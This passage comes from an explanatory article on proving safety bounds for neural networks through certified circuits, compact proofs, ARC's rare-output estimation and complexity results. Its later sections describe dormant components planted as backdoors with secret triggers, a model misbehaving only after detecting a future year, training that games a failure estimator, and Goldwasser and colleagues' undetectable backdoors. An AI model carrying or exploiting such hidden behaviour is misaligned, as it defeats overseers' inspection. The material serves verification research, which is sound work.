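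The ordinary circuits may score low partly because the search keeps removing components as long as the difference stays below δ. It can easily stop at a circuit whose difference is just under that limit, so that a tiny change in the image pushes the difference over it. Checking more images or using a stricter limit would probably make ordinary circuits more robust, but it wouldn't prove anything about the whole region.

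The results also depend on which of the model's scores a circuit must match. The main classifier experiments compared only the score for the correct class, so a circuit could pass while scoring a wrong class much higher than the model does. On MNIST, when the comparison covered all ten digits' scores, only 6% of ordinary circuits passed, even with twice the tolerance. The certified circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.1, which is most of the network.

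Wider regions had a similar effect. When Hadad and colleagues increased the permitted pixel change on MNIST from 0.005 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8 and took about two and a half times as long to find. On TaxiNet, permitting a change of 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. Matching these small networks over a wider region required almost every component.

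Finding patching-robust circuits required more computation for the largest network, where each search on CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. Between a third and two thirds of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation were patching-robust, depending on the dataset and method.

### Certifying the search instead of the circuit

*Certified Circuits* offers a proof about something else. It limits how much the discovered circuit depends on the examples used to find it, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. The method has three steps:

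1. Delete each example at random with probability p and run any existing search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the final circuit.

The vision experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. A statistical test allows for the limited number of runs, so that all the decisions hold together with 99.9% confidence. The method then tolerates up to r edits to the example set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

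r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The formula comes from comparing runs on the original set with runs on a version with r edits, using the same random deletions for both. With probability p^r, the deletions remove every edited example, and the search then runs on identical data. A component's share of runs can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. A share that starts above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. With the vision settings, one edit can lower a share of 95% to no less than 55%, but two edits could lower it to 31%, so r is 1.

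The theorem as stated is stronger than this argument supports. Under the theorem, the decision to include or exclude a component stays the same after the edits, but the proof only shows that the majority of runs stays on the same side. Suppose a search always includes a neuron unless one image is in the data. Without that image, every run includes the neuron, so the method does too. If someone adds the image, it remains after deletion in 40% of runs, so only the other 60% include the neuron. That is still a majority, but the method now abstains and leaves the neuron out of the circuit.

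In the language experiments, r was as high as 59 with p = 0.99, so each run kept an average of one prompt out of 100. Large values of r were also possible for images but needed more examples. Large values made the circuits noticeably less accurate with 50 images per class, but with 1,000 the circuits still did better than ordinary ones.

Even a valid certificate of this kind doesn't limit what the model does on new inputs. In the silent-neuron network, a search on examples between 0 and 1 excludes the neuron in every run. If someone adds the example x = 1.5, where the neuron does matter, most runs with p = 0.6 delete it, so the majority still excludes the neuron. The certificate is valid, but at x = 1.5 the model outputs 6.5 and the certified circuit outputs 1.5.

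### Measured accuracy on shifted images

*Certified Circuits* also reports large gains on images unlike those used in the search. These gains were measured on particular image sets, and the theorem doesn't predict them.

The researchers used ImageNet photographs to find a circuit for each of 100 classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier. They then ran each circuit alone, with the rest of the network set to zero, on other images of the same class. These images came from ImageNet-C (blurred images, in this test), OOD-CV (objects in unusual settings and poses) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong).

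| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

One reason the circuits score so much higher than the whole network is that each is tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%, so these scores don't show that a circuit can tell its own class from others. Someone with a new, unlabelled image also would not know which class's circuit to run.

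A safety bound depends on whether the circuit predicts the model's behaviour, and on ImageNet-A it doesn't. If the circuits are right on 94% of images and the model is right on 7%, they must disagree on at least 87%. Higher circuit accuracy on images that the model gets wrong therefore makes the circuits a less accurate description of the model.

The comparison with ordinary circuits is more informative because the same lenient test applies to both. Abstaining seems to remove components that respond to incidental features. In the circuit for digital watches, for instance, the removed neurons responded mostly to hands and wrists. A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did less well, so the strict threshold seems to add to the benefit of averaging.

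But the gain varied. With two other ways of scoring neurons, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 20% to 36% and from 24% to 28%. With a vision transformer instead of ResNet-101, the two types of circuit differed in accuracy by at most about two percentage points on any image set. The table gives each method's accuracy at the circuit size that worked best on each image set, and finding that size requires labelled images from the new environment.

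In GPT-2 small, the advantage of certified circuits was mainly that they were smaller. On all but one task, both certified and ordinary circuits were at or near 100%, but the certified ones had up to 80% fewer edges. On the remaining task, a harder version of the indirect object task with distracting clauses added, certified circuits reached 91%, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits and 79% for the full model.

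### From agreement to safety

Of the two kinds of certificate, only Hadad and colleagues' helps with the first premise of the argument for a bound. A match between the circuit and the model doesn't make either of them safe. If the model misreads a stop sign throughout a region, a circuit that matches it there misreads the sign too. Engineers still have to establish the second premise, that the safety margin is sufficient.

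For a classifier, that margin can be large. If every class score in the circuit is within δ of the model's, the gap between two scores can differ by up to 2δ between the circuit and the model. The circuit's right answer would therefore have to lead every other answer by more than 4 with the tolerance of 2 used for MNIST, and by more than 10 with the tolerance of 5 used for traffic signs. The main certificates cover only the correct class's score, so they can't guarantee the model's answer even with leads this large.

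The regions are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the change allowed for traffic signs is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary digital image, so the region around a stored photograph contains no other such image. The MNIST regions are wider, at about two and a half grey levels, but the same digit in someone else's handwriting still lies far outside. In a new environment almost no input would fall in the certified set, so the bound on the failure rate would be close to 100%.

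It is also unclear what the circuit adds when a verifier can analyse the model directly. To certify that the circuit matches the model, the verifier has to analyse both together, which is usually harder than checking a simple requirement on the model alone. The search repeats this check for every component, so it needs dozens of checks instead of the direct method's one, and someone still has to verify the circuit afterwards.

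The extra work could be worthwhile if engineers have many requirements to check on the same region. They would certify the match once and then check each requirement on the smaller circuit, provided the margins are large enough. Engineers can also use a circuit to find which components to change when a requirement fails, and understanding a network may help shorten a proof. But Hadad and colleagues measured only agreement, size and time, and their experiments don't include a case in which the circuit made it possible to prove a safety requirement that a verifier couldn't prove directly.

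### The case for bounded domains

Proofs with a limited scope can still be useful. Engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory correctly, or that a change fixes a fault without altering anything else in a stated set of cases, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash. For a neural network, a similar proof might show that, on a given set of inputs, one pathway cannot bypass a safety check, or that an edit removes a failure and preserves all other behaviour. It is still not possible to prove that a chatbot will never produce anything harmful.

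A bounded domain also helps detect redundant mechanisms. If a component outside the circuit can produce the forbidden behaviour on some input in the domain, an exhaustive search will find such an input, given enough time.

A bounded domain is most useful when the system can stay inside it. For a controller that reads five sensors, engineers can prove that the network meets a requirement for every combination of readings within certain ranges, and have the system switch to a backup when a reading falls outside them. The guarantee then holds in any environment, even an untested one, as long as the network receives readings within those ranges.

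Some of the contest's problems are of this type. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers that describe the situation. Another set of problems, cersyve, requires proofs that a controlled system stays safe when started from any state in a bounded space, rather than only near known examples. These proofs also depend on a mathematical model of how the system moves, which could be wrong. They concern entire networks rather than circuits.

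Language is harder to bound in this way. The contest's safeNLP problems concern filters that detect either medical queries or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small classifier then uses to label the sentence. For each sentence, the problems' designers generate variants with the same meaning and draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, or new paraphrases whose numbers fall outside the box.

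### How large a network verifiers can handle

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because the region and the type of network matter as much. Ladner and colleagues list problems across a wide range of sizes:

| Problem set | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (control) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | A box around variants of one sentence |
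| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | Stated ranges of flight conditions |
| ViT (photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

The contest set these problems, and tools don't solve all of them. The largest network, VGGNet16, has slightly more parameters than GPT-2 small, but some of the problems for this network let only a single pixel vary.

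Verification can take too long even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such image classifiers, with 10,000 problems for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of all problems and on 14% of those for the hardest network. That network classified 85% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable for only 60%.

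Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to certify. They multiply activations together and use other operations that are harder to approximate with straight lines than ReLU is. The ViT problems therefore use networks with only two or three layers, each with three attention heads, and replace one standard operation with a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of photographs correctly. Even GPT-2 small has at least four times as many layers, and current language models are far larger.

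## Proving a bound for a whole input distribution by explaining the weights

A compact proof is meant to cover every input a network can receive, whereas region-by-region verification mostly covers small neighbourhoods of known inputs. The proof uses an explanation of the weights to keep the calculation short. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach.

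### A program that reads the weights

A compact proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number, b. The argument proves that, for any network of the same design, b is never higher than the network's true average score on a stated distribution of inputs. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a proven lower bound on its average score. Gross and colleagues use accuracy as the score, but any formally defined measure would work.

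A program that always returns 0 satisfies the argument but is useless. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but this brute-force approach is too slow for all but the smallest input sets. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and look for programs that return a useful b with far fewer operations than brute force.

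An explanation helps by separating the parts of the network that produce its answers from the parts that are mostly noise. An ordinary ablation experiment can show that the network works without the noise, but not that the noise is always harmless. The program in a compact proof instead gives the noise the most damaging values possible within limits it calculates from the weights. If the right answer still scores highest, the network must give the right answer whatever the noise actually is. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound lower, but it can't make it false.

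### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and training used at most 2.3% of them. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on all the lists.

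The attention head adds up contributions from the numbers in the list, giving larger numbers more weight. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4. In the list (12, 31, 50, 47), the 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as the 47, and the other two get almost none.

Each number mainly raises its own logit, so the head in effect copies the number with the most weight. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers. Neither the order of the list nor the direct route from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, has much effect.

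### Checking fewer cases

Because the head's output is a weighted average, the proof can check far fewer lists. In the list (12, 31, 50, 47), the 12 and the 31 both pull the output away from 50. Replacing both with whichever does more harm can only pull it further away. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on a list if it is right on every list that keeps the same largest and last numbers and uses only one of the other numbers, such as (12, 12, 50, 47) and (31, 31, 50, 47).

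The program therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other number. This leaves about 87,000 combinations. For each one, the program checks how often the third number can appear and assumes the worst order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

The sub-cubic proofs also avoid going through every value of the third number, because they use the finding that attention falls steeply for smaller numbers. In one network, a smaller number with as much weight as the largest could raise a wrong answer's logit by around 43, while the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. If the other three numbers are each 3 below the largest, each gets about 1/41 of the largest number's weight, so together they raise a wrong answer's logit by only about 3. The program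 can bound their effect without checking which small numbers they are.

If they are each 1 below the largest, the same calculation gives about 37, far more than 7. The program then counts the list as a failure, although the networks get most such lists right. The gap the program needs is usually from 1 to 5, and in that network this requirement excluded about 6.9% of all lists.

| Proof | Cases the program goes through | Average proved accuracy | Operations |
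|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every list | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | Largest, last and one other number | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | Largest and last number | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging step | Largest and last number | 34.9% | 2^21 |

The cubic proof uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The sub-cubic proof uses 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but its bound is another 25 points weaker.

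The averaging step in the table corrects a common reason that bounds are too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 63. Their sum is always 0. But a program that finds the lowest value of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 63 for the second, and gets a total of −63. Moving the shared quantity into one part before taking the minimum removes the error. In the sub-cubic proof, a version of this step doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

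The savings grow with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations. On networks trained for that task, the cubic proof established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Why small errors compound

The more compact proofs are weaker partly because the program can't check how the unexplained parts interact without a lot of computation. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the simple patterns that account for most of the scores and found that the remainder changed the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is nearly harmless.

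Finding the 1.85, however, takes a full multiplication of the four leftover matrices, which is the expensive step the proof is meant to avoid. Cheaper methods measure each matrix separately and then multiply the measurements:

| Method | Limit on the remainder |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the result | 1.85 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiply these | 43 |
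| Find each matrix's overall size (its Frobenius norm), and multiply these | 2,732 |

Going from 0 to 63 changes the score by only about 440. With a limit of 2,732, the program can't rule out that the network pays more attention to a 0 than to a 63, so it can't prove anything useful.

Gross and colleagues found better methods, but the remainder still weakens the final bounds. One method showed that the remainder's effect was below about 6, and the proof then established 63.5% accuracy for this network. A version of the same method that needs less compute could only show that the effect was below 97, and the proved accuracy fell to 29.3%.

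The limits are loose because they assume that each matrix's noise lines up with the next matrix's noise in the most harmful way. The actual matrices look random, so their effects mostly cancel. These figures come from four matrices in a single layer. If a worst-case calculation overstated the error by a factor of three at each of ten stages, the final limit would be about 59,000 times too high.

In AXRP's *40* (2025), an AI safety podcast episode, Gross describes randomness as the biggest problem for the approach. Small values that average out to roughly zero may do nothing in the network, but this is hard to prove for the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why this noise doesn't build up. If they are right, using AI to write the proofs would save human effort but wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be no short proof to find.

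### Moving the bound to another distribution

The bounds above assume that all lists are equally likely. In an appendix, Gross and colleagues explain how to drop this assumption. The program first checks, for each group of lists, whether it can prove that the network is right. It then adds up the probabilities of the groups for which it can. For a new distribution Q, only the second step has to change.

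The argument from a circuit to a bound applies here, with the lists the program has certified as the set Z. The failure rate on Q is at most the share of Q outside Z. These networks accept only lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so every valid input is within the proof's scope. An attacker who has to choose from the certified lists can't make the network fail.

Random testing gives a better bound for the original distribution and takes little compute. A few thousand tests would show with high confidence that a typical network is over 99% accurate, while the cubic proof gives a bound of 95.31%. But the tests don't identify a set of lists on which the network is certain to be right, so we can't use them for the same calculation for Q.

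The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 lists uncertified, or 4.69% of the total. If engineers know only that no list is more than 10 times as likely under Q as before, they can bound the failure rate at about 47%. If Q consists only of uncertified lists, the proof gives no useful bound. Someone who knows Q can get a tighter bound by calculating how often it produces a certified list.

The bound from the sub-cubic proof can depend heavily on Q. Suppose the four numbers are temperatures from consecutive hours, so that the two highest are usually close together. The program counts many of these lists as failures because the gap is too small, even if the network gets nearly all of them right. Gross and colleagues warn that the bound may be poor when Q is far from uniform, because the program may devote too little computation to the inputs that matter most. Researchers could write a new program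 that checks lists with close top numbers more carefully, but the proof would be longer.

Gross and colleagues also tested whether their proofs transfer to other networks by running the same programs on all 151 networks. The mathematical argument already guaranteed that every result would be a valid bound, so they were testing whether the bounds would be high enough to be useful. The cubic bounds were consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points. This suggests that after further training, engineers could rerun the program on the new weights instead of starting again, provided the network still works in roughly the same way. Because the test varied the networks and not the inputs, it is not evidence that a bound extends to inputs the proof doesn't cover.

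### Networks with MLP layers

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP block, one of the hardest parts of a transformer to summarise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer network with an MLP block. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what information enters and leaves the MLP block, but confirmed what the block does only by running every input through it.

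Yip and colleagues found that the MLP block approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle. A formula gives the exact area, which is largest for the right answer. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's width limits its error, whichever two numbers the network is adding. A program can add up these limits in a single pass over the neurons, without running the network on any inputs.

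The error bounds were 48% to 70% of the area's average size, depending on which of four curves the program examined. The actual errors were 3% to 5%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't find a computationally efficient way to account for this. The bounds cover only the approximation inside the MLP block, so they don't prove that the network's final answers are right.

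### An idealised network

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proved bounds on the final answers of a different kind of network. Its task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs.

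Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it once gives the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others on every input. The program then calculates how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones, and certifies each input where the margin is larger than this distance. These calculations use the weights to establish the first two premises of the argument from a circuit to a bound, with the idealised network in place of the circuit.

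Across 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and returned a bound of 0% for about half. Inspection showed that many of the networks with no useful bound did not match the explanation. Among the 55 that showed no mismatch, the average bound was 91.7%.

The study also tested an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, and the program based on it returned 0% every time. The researchers who proposed that explanation had tested it with causal interventions and found no evidence against it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit and got similar results, so in this case the interventions could not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

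A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weaker evidence against it, because the program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science. They judged compact proofs promising because the method takes account of many of those criteria. Jaburi had also worked on the group-operation study.

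Language models are much harder to explain this completely. Researchers often describe their activations with sparse dictionaries, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some researchers have analysed how such a proof would work for crosscoders, dictionaries that span several layers. They didn't expect a useful bound, because a list of features doesn't explain how the features in one layer produce those in the next. If features interact strongly, a short proof gives a bound too loose to be useful, and tightening it brings the computation required back towards that of brute force. The analysis is therefore more useful for finding gaps in the explanation than for proving a bound.

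### Replacing the worst case with an estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, is developing an alternative that doesn't require proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verifying from a network's internals that it won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using a mathematical explanation instead of one in ordinary language.

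A heuristic explanation lists the important relationships among a network's parts. An estimator uses it to calculate how the network behaves on average, treating quantities as unrelated unless the explanation connects them. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01, and the network fails if their sum reaches 0.5. In the worst case they add up to 1, so a proof that uses no other facts about them can't rule out failure. If the signs are random and unrelated, the sum is typically about 0.1 from zero, and it reaches 0.5 with probability about 3 in 10 million.

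The estimate can be badly wrong if the signs are related. For example, if an overlooked mechanism makes all 100 terms change sign together, the sum reaches 0.5 half the time. Adding that mechanism to the explanation would correct the estimate, but we can't tell from the estimate whether the explanation is complete. It is therefore a prediction of the failure rate rather than a safety bound.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

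ARC has applied this idea to failures that are too rare to find by testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem as estimating the probability that a random input from a given distribution makes a model produce an output with a given property. Whether that probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20, a million random tests will almost certainly find no such output, so testing can't show which it is.

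The difference can matter a lot in a new environment. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) argues that rare failures can become much more common when the distribution shifts. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Suppose a model's failure rate under P is accurately estimated at one in 10^12, and no input is more than a million times as likely under Q as under P. The density-ratio bound then limits the failure rate on Q to one in a million. With the same density ratio, the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean tests would give no useful limit on Q. The calculation requires a finite density ratio and is only as reliable as the estimate of the failure rate under P.

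The first experiments, in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating how often language models with one to four layers would give a particular rare token as their top prediction. Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the token, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for this afterwards. If the altered sampling makes the relevant inputs a million times more common, an event with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a thousand samples, and each appearance is counted as one millionth of an occurrence. Activation extrapolation measures how the network's activations vary on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would go far enough to produce the token.

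ARC reports that the method inspired by heuristic explanations, which reasons from the activations, did better than plain random sampling but not better than searching for inputs that cause failures, at least for small models and single tokens. ARC notes that search still fails in some theoretical cases.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a newer method for estimating probabilities between about 10^−5 and 10^−9. It works with the model's activations and divides the path to a rare event into stages. If one case in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for nine stages, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, although no single stage is rare. The paper also introduces a measure for comparing estimators that still works when an estimate is zero. Comparing estimators matters for safety because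 an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste effort on a false alarm.

### Estimates from the weights alone

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind this work, is that for any network architecture and any level of precision, some method that works from the weights performs at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture.

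ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the estimates beat sampling at finding the average output of a randomly initialised network when its inputs follow a bell curve. The method carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running the neuron. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve, and the method calculates corrections for the most important departures from that shape.

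For a network of width n, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε², over a suitable range of errors and for a fixed number of layers. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It often took longer to run, though, because ARC hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

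The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling with N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar number of operations, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles.

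The method doesn't yet work for trained networks. In a random network, the departures from a bell curve follow a predictable order of importance, but training can make one particular, more complicated departure very important. ARC suspects that an estimator could still work if it were given information about which departures to track, updated after each small step of training. ARC compares the results so far to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects extending them to trained networks to be much harder.

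If that step succeeds, ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Training could lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by producing behaviour whose probability the estimator underestimates. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower its estimates.

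## Dormant components and the limits of inspection

A dormant component, such as the neuron in the silent-neuron network, does not affect the network's output on any source input but can affect it on other inputs. Training could produce such a component by accident, or an attacker could plant one as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger. A circuit that omits the component can match the model perfectly on P but fail to match it elsewhere.

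Ablation tests on source inputs missed the silent neuron because every replacement value was the same as the original. They also miss a component whose activation varies on source inputs if the variation doesn't affect later components on those inputs. Testing more prompts from P gives the same result.

As with the silent neuron, researchers can force the component to take a value it never has on P. This can show that the component could affect the network's behaviour, but not whether any real input would produce that value. To settle this, they have to find such an input or prove from the weights that none exists.

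A search for the input that activates a dormant component may fail. If the trigger is a particular sequence of ten tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences with GPT-2's vocabulary, so random prompts will almost certainly never include the right one. A guided search does better if a partly correct trigger partly activates the component, but some components respond only to the complete sequence. A proof doesn't require finding the trigger, but it has to account for the earlier weights that determine when the component activates and the later weights that determine how it affects the output.

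### Why checking a deletion is hard

Neurons can act as logic gates, so an engineer can build a network that takes a list of 0s and 1s and has one neuron that is active exactly when the list satisfies a chosen logical formula. The engineer can also make that neuron's activity change the output. Deleting the neuron then changes the output for every list that satisfies the formula, and has no effect if no such list exists. A fast general method for checking whether deleting a neuron can change a network's output would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any list satisfies a given formula.

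That decision problem is NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Confirming that a deletion is harmless is coNP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead of a solution. A polynomial-time method for either problem would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

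*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a similar result about removing one of a system's inputs, such as a sensor. Checking that one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete if the system accepts every combination of yes-or-no inputs and the auditor has a compact description of the system instead of a full table of its decisions.

Simas also gives a practical example, a classifier that reads a handwritten digit as 16 image blocks with four possible values each. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every decision. Over all 4.3 billion combinations of values, it took 15 blocks. Most of those combinations probably look nothing like a digit, so the difference matters only if the system can receive them. The full check was possible because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides its inputs into regions and gives one answer for each, so Simas could compare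 regions instead of trying every combination.

### Which circuit problems are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified many of the problems that circuit researchers try to solve. They studied networks made only of layers of neurons, like the MLP blocks in a language model. A circuit here is a set of neurons that researchers run after deleting the rest.

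| Problem | On known inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that matches the model | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that produces a target output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every matching circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
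| Check that removing any few neurons from a given set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a matching circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Unknown |

"Hard" means at least as difficult as the complete problems of that type. These are worst-case results, so they rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a method could still be fast for many networks.

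To prove that the first problem is hard on a known input, Adolfi and colleagues use the puzzle of finding a group of people who all know one another. They turn the puzzle into a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair's neuron activates only if the circuit includes both people's neurons. For a group of four, the output neuron needs six active pairs, so a circuit of 12 neurons (1 + 4 + 6 + 1) that gives the right output exists exactly when such a group does. The puzzle is NP-complete when the size of the group can grow, so the circuit problem is hard too. It is hard even for shallow networks, since this one has only four layers.

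Requiring a match on every input makes the problem harder. Running a circuit is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs requires ruling out every counterexample, which is a coNP-complete problem. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems combine a search for a solution with this kind of check.

A safety bound doesn't need the smallest circuit, so the difficulty of finding it may not be an obstacle. Having to check a given circuit on every input is a more serious problem, as the logical formula example shows.

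The last problem in the table is easy on a known input. Researchers can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that change still matches the model, and it needs the last neuron they deleted. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal because it may contain other neurons that it doesn't need. They argue that popular automatic search methods are well suited to finding such circuits, which would help explain why the circuits these methods find can be larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

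Checking for backup mechanisms is also feasible when researchers suspect only a few neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and a computer can try deleting each subset in turn on a known input. Researchers can cover every possible input this way only if the network also has few input neurons.

### What the hardness results assume

The results in the table rule out polynomial-time methods only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard version of the problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic presented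 its refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The new algorithms take less than exponential time, but nobody has shown that 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time. The NP-hardness results therefore still stand, but they no longer give a reason to expect exponential running time.

The refutation matters more for another group of results, in which Adolfi and colleagues prove that many of these problems stay hard even when features such as the network's depth or the circuit's size are small. These proofs assume that FPT ≠ W[1], which roughly means that no method for problems like finding k people who all know one another can confine the rapid growth in computing time to k alone.

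If FPT equaled W[1], 3-SAT would have an algorithm faster than exponential. Anyone who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis therefore had a strong reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis's refutation removes that reason, but doesn't show that the two are equal. The theorems are still valid, but the assumption behind them has less support.

### Backdoors that efficient inspectors cannot detect

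A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its cases are easy, so these results don't show that an attacker can reliably hide a backdoor. To show that, researchers use cryptography, which relies on problems whose typical cases seem hard.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key. Anyone with the key can turn a rejected application into an approved one by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank may be unable to discover this:

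| What the bank has | What no efficient method can do | Which classifiers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the classifier | Find an input where the backdoored and original classifiers differ | Any | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the weights and training data | Tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one | Those trained with random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
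| All the weights and training data | Tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

The guarantee that covers any classifier doesn't apply if the bank can read the weights. The other two guarantees still apply, but only to simple training methods that choose many of the network's weights at random. The attacker follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These results don't prove that an attacker can do the same to a modern language model.

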